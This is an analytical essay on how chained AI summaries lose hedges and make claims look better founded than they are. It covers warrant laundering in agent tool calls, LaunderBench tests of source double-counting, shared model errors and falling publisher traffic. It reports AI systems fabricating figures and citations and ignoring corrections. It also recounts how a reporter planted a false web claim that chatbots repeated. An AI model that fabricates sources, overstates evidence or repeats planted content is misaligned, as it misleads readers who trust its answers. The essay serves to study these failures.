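An AI agent that works for days can periodically summarize its record and continue from the summary, so later summaries are partly based on earlier ones. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls the result "summarization drift". Each pass drops details that came up rarely, until the agent has only a generic version of its history. For example, it could lose a user's instruction, mentioned once, never to delete a certain folder.

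Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, tested repeated summarization with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that read a long document in pieces and had to remember twelve facts from it. When the model kept overwriting its memory with a new summary, it recalled 33% to 56% of the facts at the end, and it did worst when it summarized most often. When the software archived the original pieces and fetched the relevant one for each question, recall stayed near 95%. A stronger model would presumably write better summaries, but it still couldn't recover a fact it had left out.

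Summaries of summaries seem to be least reliable about numbers and dates. *AgentMemBench* (2026) describes earlier work in which such summaries kept surprisingly high recall after removing more than 96% of the text, but became less faithful as compression increased, particularly about quantities and times.

### What stops the decay

The archive worked because every answer was one step from the original, however long the agent had been running. In the formula, a relay that goes back to a true source passes on a true claim with probability *a*, or 0.95, whatever happened earlier in the chain. If each relay consults the original half the time and otherwise uses the previous summary, the probability never falls below about 0.91. Even if only one relay in five consults the original, the probability stays at about 0.84 or higher, well above 0.67.

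Copying quotations from each summary into the next preserves the quoted words, and software can check them against the original at any step. Zeng's strong model kept every fact through six relays when instructed to convey everything and leave names, numbers and codes exactly as they were. Without such an instruction, quotations are among the first things lost, as the Riverside chains showed.

Another method is to stop rewriting old notes. *ConCise* (2026) compares a running summary, which a model rewrites after each round of research, with a list to which the model only adds conclusions. Rewriting can't restore information that the previous version lost, so a running summary can only get worse on matters that the agent doesn't look up again. With the list, the model compresses each conclusion only once. However, the list grows with every round, and a conclusion that was wrong when added stays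 wrong.

*Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (2026) describes a case in which going back to the source stopped an error in one branch of a group of AI agents, but not in the notes of the agent that introduced it. On 6 October, one agent that managed investments found a day-old Associated Press item about an attack in Kuwait that had killed six American soldiers, and told other agents that the attack was a fresh escalation. A second agent published the claim as its own 2 minutes and 20 seconds later, and a third used it in its reasoning. A fourth did its own research, found that the soldiers had died in March and that the item was retrospective, and published a correction seven and a half minutes after the original claim. The first agent received the correction the next day but kept copying its own notes, which on 9 October still described a new attack.

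Comparing separate chains can reveal errors even when the original is unavailable. Hooper calculated that if ten chains have each fallen to half credibility and all agree, the report regains a credibility of 1,023/1,024. That figure is far too high for a yes-or-no claim, since ten sources that are each right half the time are no better than ten coin flips. It is more reasonable for a specific detail, because two chains that independently garble a name will rarely produce the same wrong name. Comparison still helps with yes-or-no claims, but less. If three independent chains are each right 73% of the time, as after ten steps in the table, the majority is right about 82% of the time.

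### Why relays built on one model err together

Hooper's calculation and the majority vote both require the chains to make mistakes independently. Ten summaries from one model don't meet that condition, even if each comes from a fresh conversation. Word choice varies randomly between runs, but the training is the same, and so is whatever makes a sentence easy to misread.

Suppose a model misreads one sentence in ten. If its mistakes were random and it summarized a text three separate times, it would misread a given sentence all three times with a probability of 1 in 1,000. But if the model always reverses a certain kind of double negative, and one sentence in ten contains one, it will make the same mistake about that sentence in all three summaries. Comparing the summaries would therefore reveal the model's random mistakes, but not the mistakes it makes every time.

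Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains suggest such habits. The 100 Riverside chains ran independently, yet all of them kept the name of the city and most dropped the hedges. Someone who compared ten of the final texts would have found that they largely agreed and might have concluded that the original article contained no hedges.

Comparing summaries from different developers' models should help more, since Perez and colleagues found that models pull texts towards different levels. But several models could easily drop the same restriction, because nearly all those that Peters and Chin-Yee tested leaned towards broader conclusions. Chaining different models together is not a substitute for comparing their summaries. In Mohamed and colleagues' French chains, Llama and Mistral together lost more than either did alone, and in the Thai chains the mixture did better than Mistral but worse than Llama.

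The chains also share their source. If a clerk at Harrow Bay miscopied the dates, ten summarizers with no tendencies in common would still report the same wrong recovery times.

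## When a summary makes a claim look better founded than it is

If ten summaries all give the same wrong recovery times, a reader may well take their agreement as confirmation. The claim then seems to have ten sources, even though the researchers' evidence hasn't changed.

### What counts as laundering

Laundering happens when a claim passes through a trusted channel and people or software then treat it as better founded, even though it gained no evidence along the way. The term alludes to money laundering, in which criminals run cash through a legitimate business so that it looks like honest earnings.

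A summary can make a claim look better founded even when its wording is faithful to the source. Imagine that a model puts the faithful summary of the Harrow Bay trial in a weekly briefing for a hospital's drug committee, which treats everything in the briefing as settled. The summary still contains "may" and "unblinded", and a checker who compared it with the report would find nothing wrong. But the committee would treat one cautious finding as more certain than the researchers claimed.

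Fabrication differs from laundering because a fabricated claim has no source. For example, Claude made up a 27% improvement in memory and attributed it to Illingworth's paper. People can then launder a fabricated claim, for instance by citing the paper for it. Weakening is an actual loss of warrant, which happens as a claim passes through a chain of summaries. A reader who allows for this loss and becomes less confident has weaker grounds for the claim but hasn't laundered it.

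Laundering also differs from the cases Edmund Gettier described in 1963, in which someone has good reasons for a true belief but is right only by luck. Piñeros Glasscock (2021), in *Acquittal from Knowledge Laundering*, describes a customer who has carefully established that the owner of a repair shop is honest. The owner dies, and the customer unknowingly takes his car to the owner's twin brother, who inspects it and correctly tells him that it needs a new belt. Piñeros Glasscock thinks the customer doesn't know this, because his belief depends on a mistake about whom he is talking to. But the brother did inspect the car, so the claim is as well founded as the customer thinks it is and has not been laundered. Laundered claims can also be false, unlike the beliefs in Gettier cases.

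*Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the narrower term "citation laundering" for a link to a relevant source that makes an overstated claim look warranted. In one example, a passage says each Ebola patient infects around 1.5 to 2.0 people, and an answer cites it for the exact figure of 2.0. The researchers had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, score 198 pairs of claims. Both claims in a pair cited the same passage, but one matched it and the other went slightly beyond it. When asked simply whether the passage supported the claim, the models failed to score the matching claim higher in 47% of cases. Asking how strong a claim the passage warranted reduced this to about 25%.

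### The car in the driveway

The philosopher John MacFarlane introduced the idea in his 2005 paper "Knowledge Laundering". He was criticizing subject-sensitive invariantism, the view of Jason Stanley and others that high stakes make knowledge harder to get. MacFarlane combined that view with a common assumption about testimony, that a hearer who responsibly accepts a knowledgeable speaker's word comes to know what the speaker knows.

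In Piñeros Glasscock's version of MacFarlane's example, Arnold and Beth share a car and have the only keys. Beth is out, deciding whether to insure the car, so it matters a lot to her whether it is in the driveway. Arnold wants to go shopping, and he phones to ask her where it is. Beth doesn't know, but she tells him that she hasn't moved it. He concludes that it is in the driveway and, with little at stake, he knows this. Two hours later Beth phones Arnold, expecting him to be at home, and asks whether the car is there. He isn't at home, but he tells her that it is. If the view about stakes and the assumption about testimony are both right, Beth now knows where the car is. Yet her only evidence is her own remark, which has come back to her through Arnold.

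MacFarlane concluded that we must reject either the view about stakes or the assumption about testimony, and some later philosophers rejected the view about stakes. Piñeros Glasscock replies that the assumption about testimony is too simple on any theory of knowledge. Edmund acted responsibly and the twin knew about the belt, but Edmund still didn't come to know about it. A hearer must therefore also meet any other conditions for knowledge. Someone who thinks that stakes matter can add the condition that the stakes must not be too high for the evidence, and then Beth learns nothing from Arnold.

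This seems to rescue the view about stakes, but whichever theory is right, Arnold's answer shouldn't make Beth more confident. If she was 95% sure before she phoned, she should still be 95% sure afterwards, because his answer rests only on what she told him. She will probably become more confident anyway, since she thinks he can see the driveway. An AI summary could mislead someone in the same way. A doctor who writes online that the Harrow Bay drug looks promising might later ask a chatbot about it and read that "some clinicians report good results", when that claim is based only on the doctor's own post.

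### Claims that cross a software boundary

*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents. The software that runs an agent lets a model call tools, such as a database search, and adds the results to the model's input. Some tools are language models. In one example, an agent calls a "risk assessor" tool to evaluate a task. The tool passes the request to a second model and returns that model's guess, "High risk", in the same form as a database record.

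Romanchuk and Bondar write the warrant of a claim *P* as a pair,

warrant(*P*) = ⟨*O*, *I*⟩,

where *O* is the set of observations behind the claim and *I* is the set of rules that lead from them to it. A step adds warrant only if it brings in a new observation or a new rule whose correctness someone has established independently. Semantic laundering occurs when a claim with weak warrant crosses a boundary such as a tool call and comes out with strong warrant, although no such step took place. Read literally, this is impossible, because a claim with the same observations and rules has the same warrant. They evidently mean that the software assigns it a stronger status.

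They base this on what they call the Warrant Erosion Principle, which holds that warrant does not carry over by default when a process interprets or generates text, and that a system needs an explicit guarantee to preserve it. The claim is modest because it allows for interpreters and summarizers that do preserve warrant. The rates at which models drop hedges give it plenty of support.

Their main result, the Theorem of Inevitable Self-Licensing, is that software cannot avoid circular justification if it meets three conditions:

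1. It handles the agent's statements and the tools' outputs as the same kind of thing.
2. It accepts any tool's result as an observation, whatever kind of tool produced it.
3. It gives each claim a status, such as fit to assert or fit to assert only conditionally, and text from a model can influence that status.

In the proof, an agent makes a claim and sends it to a tool containing a second model. The second model's reply counts as an observation, so it affects the status of the agent's claim. Model-generated claims therefore help determine the status of other model-generated claims, which Romanchuk and Bondar regard as circular. In their view, a better second model would not remove the circularity, because even an ideal one produces statements, not observations.

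The proof establishes less than the theorem's name suggests. Reasoning is circular when a claim supports itself, directly or through other claims, and two claims can be of the same kind without either doing so. When one witness confirms another's account, both are giving testimony, but there is no circle if each saw the event separately. Likewise, the second model might open the Harrow Bay report and find that the agent left out "may". Its reply would lower the status of the agent's claim for a reason from outside both models. The three conditions show that nothing in such software prevents laundering. This is a useful warning, but the conditions don't make laundering inevitable.

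Romanchuk and Bondar propose labeling every tool as an observer, a computation, or a generator. An observer, such as a sensor or database query, returns information about the state of the world. A computation, such as a sort or filter, transforms existing observations in a fixed way. A generator, such as a language model, produces new statements, which the software must never count as observations.

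Labels would keep readers from mistaking the risk assessor for a database, but these three categories don't separate good evidence from bad. People generate statements too, and if interpretation always disqualified a statement as evidence, a doctor's diagnosis and the Harrow Bay report would be ruled out along with a model's summary. Many entries in a hospital database began as something a person wrote, such as a nurse's note that a patient had slept better, and the note would count as an observation once a query returned it. Computations can also mislead. A program that counts the web pages containing a claim follows a fixed procedure, but if the pages copied one another, its total would make one source look like many.

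A generator can also provide evidence if people have measured how reliable it is. Take a model that flags pneumonia in 90% of the records of patients who have it and 5% of the records of patients who don't. If a patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia, a flag should raise it to

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.82.

Doctors reason the same way about imperfect blood tests. Romanchuk and Bondar accept verified algorithms as rules but exclude random generation, though randomness seems irrelevant once the error rates are known. Their erosion principle allows a guarantee of this kind, but they label generated text weak in every case. The calculation requires error rates from similar patients. It also requires that the doctor hasn't already counted the evidence behind the flag, such as an X-ray result she used to arrive at the 20%.

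### Counting one report twice

Counting the same evidence twice is probably the easiest way to launder a claim by accident. A reader who gives a claim a 20% chance of being true puts the odds at 1 to 4. If a report is four times as likely to appear when the claim is true as when it is false, it multiplies the odds by 4. Two independent reports give

1/4 × 4 × 4 = 4,

or a probability of 0.8. If both reports copied a single earlier one, only one factor of 4 belongs in the calculation. The odds are then even, and the probability is 0.5. A reader who mistook five copies for five independent reports would reach 0.996.

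Often the reader can't tell whether two reports are independent. Assume there is an even chance that one copied the other, and that an original report would make the claim 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. The probability that both reports make the claim is then 0.72 if it is true (halfway between 0.64 for independent reports and 0.8 for copies) and 0.12 if it is false (halfway between 0.04 and 0.2). Together the reports multiply the odds by 6, which raises the probability of the claim from 0.2 to 0.6. One report alone would raise it to 0.5 and two independent reports would raise it to 0.8, so an even chance of copying removes two-thirds of what the second report would have added.

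*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested whether models make this mistake. It gave twelve models sets of five web pages about invented subjects, such as the founding date of a town. In 100 sets, every page traced back to one weak source, for instance an anonymous forum post whose writer admitted to guessing. In 96 matching sets, at least two independent primary records backed the claim.

In a second experiment, all the pages had the same neutral style and nobody admitted to guessing. Only the citations differed, so the claim went back to either one registry entry or two independent ones. The table shows how often eight of the models presented the claim as established.

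| Model | One weak source | Independent records | Neutral pages, one origin | Neutral pages, two origins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 100% | 68% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 79% | 53% | 62% |
| o3 | 5% | 100% | 12% | 71% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% | 4% | 93% |
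| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 92% | 0% | 50% |

Haiku and Sonnet looked careful in the first experiment, but they were mostly responding to the wording of the weak source. When only the citations differed, their answers hardly changed. Of the twelve models, only GPT-5.5, o3 and Opus clearly distinguished one origin from two. One registry entry may be enough evidence to accept a claim, so the acceptances in the fourth column aren't all mistakes. The scoring recorded only whether a model presented the claim as established, so it could have missed smaller changes in confidence.

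The six models that accepted the largest number of weakly sourced claims mentioned agreement between several sources in 79% of their explanations for accepting them.

The percentages depend heavily on the test material. GPT-4o-mini accepted 96 of the 100 weak-source sets that Claude Opus wrote, but only 25 of 60 sets that two other models wrote. Every set showed which page cited which, whereas real web pages often copy without a citation. The results therefore can't show how common the problem is in real searches.

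A model can also recognize a weak source and then lose that information when it writes a summary. When asked directly, GPT-4o correctly labelled 97 of the 100 weak cases. Jiao and colleagues then had it answer from its own briefing, without the pages, and it presented the claim as established 76 times. When they attached its label to the briefing, it did so 3 times. So labels help if they describe where a particular claim came from instead of what kind of tool delivered it.

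But a wrong label can also make a weak claim look well founded. A weaker model wrongly labelled 41 of the weak claims as independently sourced. Four models then answered from its briefings and labels, and presented those claims as established in 159 of 164 answers.

### Claims that returned with better credentials

In 2008 an American student wrote in Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, that it was also called the "Brazilian aardvark", a name he had made up. Newspapers began to use the name, and Wikipedia later cited one of them as its source. A reader who checked the footnote would have found a real article that supported the sentence, though both came from the student's joke. The cartoonist Randall Munroe named this kind of loop "citogenesis" in 2011.

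Other people plant claims on purpose. In early 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain described, in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, how he got both products to praise his skill at eating hot dogs. He told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that he had posted an article on his own website ranking technology journalists by this skill. He put himself first, citing an invented contest in South Dakota. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating his ranking as fact.

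The models accurately reported a claim that Germain had fabricated, so a checker who compared their answers with his article would have passed them. Germain pointed out that people who find such a claim through ordinary search results can see that it comes from his own site and suspect bias, whereas in a chatbot's answer it seems to come from Google or OpenAI. He found companies doing the same thing for profit, including one whose fake study had led to favourable AI answers about a medical product.

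Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take the title from Germain with an article of her own, but failed. Germain thinks one reason is that his BBC article had repeated the claim. If he is right, that article counted as further support for the claim even though it explained that the claim was false.

Gizmodo later found that Google and ChatGPT had stopped naming him. Google's overview now described "a recent study" in which made-up blog posts had tricked AI systems, and it linked to neither his blog nor his BBC article. The "study" was probably his experiment. If so, the corrected overview presented a reporter's stunt as a study.

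A large consultancy has far more authority than a personal website. In October 2025 KPMG published a report on how companies use AI agents to serve customers, and GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examined its 45 citations. Only 5 accurately identified a real source. Most of the citations, 28, seemed to refer to something real but had paraphrased titles, wrong authors or other false details. The other 12 were too vague to trace.

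GPTZero compared 33 of the citations with their likely sources. The source supported the report's claim in 12 cases, partly supported it in 7 and did not support it in 14. For example, KPMG cited a 2019 press release as evidence that a Japanese railway was using AI agents, but the release doesn't mention AI. In the source it cited for a Dutch telecoms company, "agents" referred to people rather than AI.

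GPTZero suspects that an AI research tool made up many of these claims when someone asked it for examples of AI agents. KPMG first made them look better founded by publishing them in a report under its own name, with footnotes. Trade publications and a Czech newspaper then repeated claims from the report, and ChatGPT and Gemini cited it.

GPTZero sells software that detects such citations, so it benefits from the publicity. But according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients*, the Financial Times verified the errors. UBS, the NHS, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London disputed what KPMG wrote about them.

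Other consultancies have had similar trouble. AB magazine, a publication for accountants, reports that EY Canada recalled a report in May 2026 after an investigation found hallucinations in up to 60% of its references. OECD's *PwC Middle East Reports Found Riddled with AI-Generated Misinformation* (2026) describes fake footnotes and fabricated citations in four reports. The OECD entry is labelled as an AI-generated summary of GPTZero's findings, so someone who read both the entry and GPTZero's own account would still have only one investigation to rely on. The Financial Times added evidence about KPMG because its reporters checked for themselves and could have found that GPTZero was wrong.

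### When comparing sources adds warrant

A summary can legitimately give a claim more support than any single source does. If a model finds the Harrow Bay report and an independent trial with the same result, it can reasonably state the finding with more confidence than either team did, and refusing to do so would also be a mistake. In the first of Jiao and colleagues' experiments, Claude Sonnet presented only 79% of the independently recorded claims as established, partly because it distrusted the placeholder web addresses. When the request didn't mention the strength of the evidence, it accepted 94 of the 96 claims.

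Choosing between sources can also add warrant. If two pages disagree and a reader can't tell which is right, a model that picks the right one 80% of the time can raise the reader's confidence from 50% to 80%. The gain comes from the model's skill at judging sources, so the reader needs some evidence of that skill. Links to reputable sites are poor evidence, since AI Overviews that cited more credible sites were hardly any better supported.

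Selection can mislead if a model chooses pages because they agree. Suppose ten independent pages would each contain a claim 80% of the time if it is true and 20% if it is false. If a reader picks two at random and both contain the claim, its probability should rise from 20% to 80%, as in the earlier calculation. But if a model searches all ten and shows the reader two that contain the claim, without mentioning the rest, the probability should rise only to about 29%, because a false claim would appear on at least two of the ten pages about 62% of the time. A reader who raises the probability to 80% would be far too confident, even though the two pages are independent and both support the claim.

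To tell a real gain in support from laundering, a reader can ask whether a step would probably have turned out differently if the claim were false. A second trial of an ineffective drug would probably find no benefit, so a good result is evidence that the drug works. Copying an existing page adds no evidence, because the copy will contain the same claim whether or not it is true. The same goes for moving a claim into a briefing or passing it through a tool that checks nothing.

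A summary can distinguish the evidence from the news coverage of it in a few words. For example, "One unblinded trial, which four newspapers reported, found that the drug may help" makes clear that there is one source, not five.

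## Effects on what a society knows

Someone who mistakes one source for five is overconfident, but a friend who has read the original report may correct them. Societies depend on such corrections, which may become rarer if most people read summaries from the same few language models.

### How people know things they cannot check

No one person can run a drug trial, wire a hospital and draft a mortgage contract, but a town may have people who can do each, and everyone else can rely on them. John Hardwig, who described the physics paper with 99 authors, argued in 1985 that such dependence on experts is unavoidable and reasonable. A patient who insisted on assessing all the medical evidence alone would probably end up with worse beliefs than one who trusted a good doctor. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, also start from the premise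 that no one has the time, ability or resources to master every subject.

This works only if somebody catches the mistakes that experts and relays make. Other specialists catch some, and laypeople can catch others because their intermediaries differ. If one newspaper writes that the Harrow Bay drug "speeds recovery" and another that it "may shorten recovery in adults", a reader who sees both has reason to look further, even without medical knowledge.

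### When everyone is wrong together

Suppose two societies each have 1,000 people who want to know whether a claim is true. In the first, each person relies on a different intermediary, and each intermediary is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. In the second, everyone relies on the same summarizer, which is also wrong 10% of the time.

| | 1,000 independent intermediaries | One summarizer |
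|---|---|---|
| Average number of people who are wrong | 100 | 100 |
| Chance that two people disagree | 18% | 0% |
| Chance that most people are wrong | Almost zero | 10% |

In the first society, about 100 people are wrong about any given claim, and each of them can find out by talking to others. Someone who asks three people has a 99.9% chance of hearing the right answer from at least one. In the second society, everyone is right about the same nine claims in ten and wrong about the tenth, so asking other people doesn't help because they all give the same answer.

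Each person may still have a good reason to choose the shared summarizer. If it were wrong only 5% of the time, everyone who switched to it would halve their errors, but they would all be wrong about the same one claim in twenty. In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed a similar problem in which organizations all adopt the same scoring rule. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarizes their result as showing that a shared rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than independent, less consistent judgements would.

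Real societies fall between these extremes. Newspapers often copy the same news agency, so their errors have never been fully independent. AI Overviews change from one search to the next, so two people who ask Google the same question may see different mistakes. The danger comes from mistakes that a model makes every time and mistakes that several companies' models share.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for shared mistakes in forecasting. Three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, estimated the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people in earlier research. If *n* equally good forecasters have errors that correlate at *r*, averaging them is as useful as averaging

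*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. At 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and adding more such models could never raise this above 1.3. At 0.2, three people are worth about 2.1.

The 0.77 probably overstates how much the models have in common. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors, even if they shared no information. The figures for people come from other research and may not be comparable. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the related point that models may agree more than chance predicts simply because some questions are easy and others hard.

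Spiro also checked whether the models' errors had spread to people on Metaculus, a forecasting website. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, the forecasters' predictions shifted towards the models' answers, but no more than their general movement towards the truth would explain. This is weak evidence that people resist such errors, because the study was too small to detect a modest effect, it compared predictions only a few months apart, and the forecasters were considerably more accurate than the models. People who look up something they know nothing about are more likely than these forecasters to adopt the model's answer.

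### Fewer visits to the original pages

A summarizer also depends on people who find things out, and many of them rely on website visitors to fund their work. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran a randomized experiment to test whether AI Overviews keep visitors away. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 people in the United States, who installed an extension in their desktop browsers for two weeks. Google worked as usual for 396 people. For another 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up. The rest used Google's AI Mode, and so many of them dropped out that Agarwal and Sen treat those results as exploratory. Over 95% of people in the two main groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

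About 42% of searches triggered an overview. On these searches, people who saw the overview made an average of 0.38 clicks to outside websites, compared with 0.61 for people whose overview was hidden, a reduction of 38%. Overviews also raised the share of these searches that led to no outside website from 54% to 72%. On searches that did not trigger an overview, the two groups behaved much the same, which is strong evidence that the overviews caused the difference.

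Hiding the overviews did not make people less satisfied with their searches. In a later article for ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen update the fall in clicks to 39.8%. They add that people who clicked despite an overview stayed no longer on the pages they reached, although Google has said that overviews send websites better visitors.

The 38% fall applies only to searches with an overview. Across all searches, the same figures imply a fall of about 16%. This overall fall would be larger if Google showed overviews more often.

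Few of the remaining clicks go to the pages an overview cites. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which observed a panel of users without changing what they saw, found that people clicked a cited source on 1% of visits to pages with an overview. That is far below the 34% who told Ipsos they would click a link to a media site, though the Ipsos figure is a share of people, not of visits.

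Wikipedia offers another test, because it publishes its traffic figures and overviews often cite it. Google launched overviews in the United States earlier than in most other countries, so Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compare visits to English articles before and after the launch with visits to the same articles in other languages. If traffic would otherwise have followed the same trend in every language, any additional fall in English is due to the overviews.

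The first version of their paper, in February 2026, put that fall at about 15%, a figure that Xu and colleagues repeat. A revised version in October puts it at about 5%. The first estimate was too high, probably because it compared falls in the number of views rather than percentage falls. In the first version's data, average daily views per article fell from 1,458 to 1,216 in English, and from about 153 to 133 in the four comparison languages. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan subtracted the smaller fall from the larger one, which left about 221 views, or 15% of the English figure. This comparison is misleading because articles with 153 views a day could not have lost 221. In percentages, English views fell by 16.6% and the others by 13.5%, so English lost only about 4% relative to the other languages.

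The revised version compares percentage changes and counts only visits directly from search engines. English traffic fell by 5.45% relative to German and 4.82% relative to French, or roughly 100 million visits a month. A comparison with Japanese over a shorter period showed a 16.5% fall, so the size of the effect is still uncertain. These figures include readers outside the United States and searches that showed no overview. The loss on searches with an overview must have been larger, so the revised estimate doesn't conflict with Agarwal and Sen's.

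Even a modest loss of visitors can make an article too unprofitable to write. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that advertising brings in about $9 to $31 per thousand page views. At $20, a local news report with 10,000 views earns $200. If it cost $180 to produce, a 16% fall in views would turn a $20 profit into a $12 loss. If the newspaper stopped producing such reports, the summarizer would have none to summarize. At least half of the pages that AI Overviews cite carry display advertising, according to Xu and colleagues, so many of their publishers face this calculation.

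Other sources are less exposed. The Harrow Bay researchers would run their trial even if nobody visited the hospital's website. Wikipedia has no advertising, but it needs volunteers and donors, who usually start as visitors. Cyber Daily's *Wikipedia says AI is hurting traffic* (2025) reports that human visits fell by 8% in a year, which the Wikimedia Foundation blamed on generative AI and social media. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* quotes the foundation's warning that fewer visits may mean fewer volunteers and donors. Visitors also correct mistakes, so a false name for the coati will last longer if fewer people read the article.

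None of these studies measured whether people have published less as a result. If people do publish less, letting publishers withdraw from overviews may not help much, because Google can still write an overview from other pages and readers will still click less. Agarwal and Sen suggest more prominent links and licensing payments, though they worry that large publishers would negotiate better payments than small ones.

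### When models summarize pages that models wrote

If fewer people write for the web, more of its text may come from models. An idea from 2024 shaped the early debate about this. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that models trained repeatedly on their own output lose variety and eventually produce nonsense, a process they called model collapse. *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) explains the mechanism with a die. In ten rolls of a fair die, there is about a 16% chance that no 2 comes up. If someone then built a new die to match those rolls, it would have no 2, and neither would any later die built from its rolls.

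Andrew Peterson applied a similar idea to people and called it knowledge collapse. If AI answers are cheap and cluster around common views, people may stop looking for rarer knowledge. In his main simulation, making AI content 20% cheaper left public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth. He also pointed out that people, unlike models, can choose to look elsewhere if they think it's worthwhile.

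Training on AI text has not harmed models as many feared. They have improved greatly since 2024, even as AI text has spread across the web. Developers can keep older human writing and filter what they add, whereas experiments on this problem mostly replaced human text with model text. Researchers have since begun to study what happens when models search the web and find pages that models wrote.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share had been growing by about 8 percentage points a year. The estimate is based on 5.1 million pages and corrects for the errors of AI detectors. The share was 27.5% on the least-connected sites, such as those of small businesses, but only 11.6% on the few hundred most central ones. AI-edited pages can still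 contain first-hand knowledge, as when a dog-walking business has a model tidy up its own price list.

AI search tools cite these pages. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four tools 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. About 16% of the cited pages they could read appeared to be AI-generated, ranging from 7% for ChatGPT to 28% for Copilot. The detector may have missed many more, since in a separate test it classified nearly a third of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written as human-written. If it missed the same proportion of AI-generated pages in the study, and never mistook human writing for AI writing, the true share would be about 23%. That is close to the share for the web as a whole, so the tools may do little to avoid such pages.

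Google's AI Overviews may favour AI-generated documents. *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries* (Kakimov, Tan and colleagues, 2026) examined searches on topics such as health and money. It found that the overviews cited AI-generated documents more often than human-written ones, even after accounting for each document's search ranking. One possible reason is that people use models to write pages that answer common questions directly, and such pages are easy to cite.

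In a simulation, Druck and Smith of the firm Graphite asked a model a question, had it expand its answer into an online article, added the article to the pages it could read, and asked again. In one example, GPT-5.2 named the best streamers on Twitch, a video site. At first its ten answers differed, and some streamers appeared in only two of them. After five rounds, all ten answers named the same people. When Druck and Smith repeated the whole simulation, the answers settled on different streamers.

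In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. A single article written by the model could start this, because the model cited its own articles more than others of similar quality, including other AI-generated ones. Nothing similar happened when no such articles were added.

The simulations make collapse easier than it would be on the real web. Nobody published anything new while they ran, and in two of the three designs the model always received its own articles, whether or not a search would have found them. The questions also had no single correct answer, so the simulations show a loss of variety but not necessarily of accuracy. Still, someone who asked the collapsed model ten times would get the same answer every time and might mistake this for a consensus, when it reflected only which answer the model happened to publish first.

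### Wider access and cheaper checking

These risks have to be weighed against what people would read without summaries. When Agarwal and Sen hid the overviews, 54% of the affected searches still led to no outside website. Many people would never open a 90-page hospital report, and a faithful summary may be their only access to it. A summary can also put technical or foreign-language material into words readers understand.

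Overviews may also lead people to better sources. Xu and colleagues found that the websites cited in overviews were more credible, on average, than those on the first page of search results, though an earlier study by other researchers found the opposite. Nearly 30% of the cited websites did not appear on that first page, so most people would probably never have seen them otherwise.

Checking also takes less time, since a reader can give a claim to a second summarizer in seconds. If each summarizer is wrong about 10% of claims and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about only 1%. They will disagree about 18%, and the reader can look those up. If they share most of their errors and are both wrong about 8% of claims, they will disagree about only 4%, and a reader who compares them will catch only a fifth of each one's mistakes. Comparing a summary with its source avoids this problem,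 and models can help with that too.

A shared summarizer also makes a mistake easier to correct once somebody finds it. In the society with 1,000 intermediaries, about 100 people have to learn separately that they were wrong. With one summarizer, the company can correct the answer for everyone at once, but only if someone outside the summarizer's influence notices the error and the company listens to them.

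Marchal and colleagues propose ways to make AI intermediaries trustworthy. These intermediaries would have to demonstrate competence, make claims that others can test and show good intellectual habits. Society would also keep technical records of where information came from and create "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect people's ability to cope without AI. Moldoveanu and Baum (2026), in *Adversarial Social Epistemology for Assemblies of Humans and Large Language Models*, similarly propose auditing chains of testimony, because people can exploit the trust these chains rely on.

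Good records of origin would help with model-written pages, because a summarizer could detect that ten articles came from one model's answer. Competence would reduce errors, but everyone could still make the same ones, and people might become less alert to them. Marchal and colleagues all work at Google, which makes AI Overviews, so it matters that outsiders can test whether a system meets these standards.

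### Why other intermediaries still matter

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* is more pessimistic. Search engines used to return a list of documents for people to judge, whereas a chatbot merges them into one fluent answer. The paper calls the result "Epistemia", a state in which plausible language replaces evaluating evidence and people feel they know something without having judged it. On this view, better models could worsen the problem, because people would have even less reason to evaluate what they read.

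This asks too much of individual readers. If Hardwig is right, people have always known most things without judging the evidence themselves, and a patient who trusts a good doctor is not under an illusion. A society needs somebody to judge the evidence, and others need to hear when the answer is wrong. The paper's concern is more convincing when applied to a whole society, because if nobody compares sources, there is no way to discover shared mistakes.

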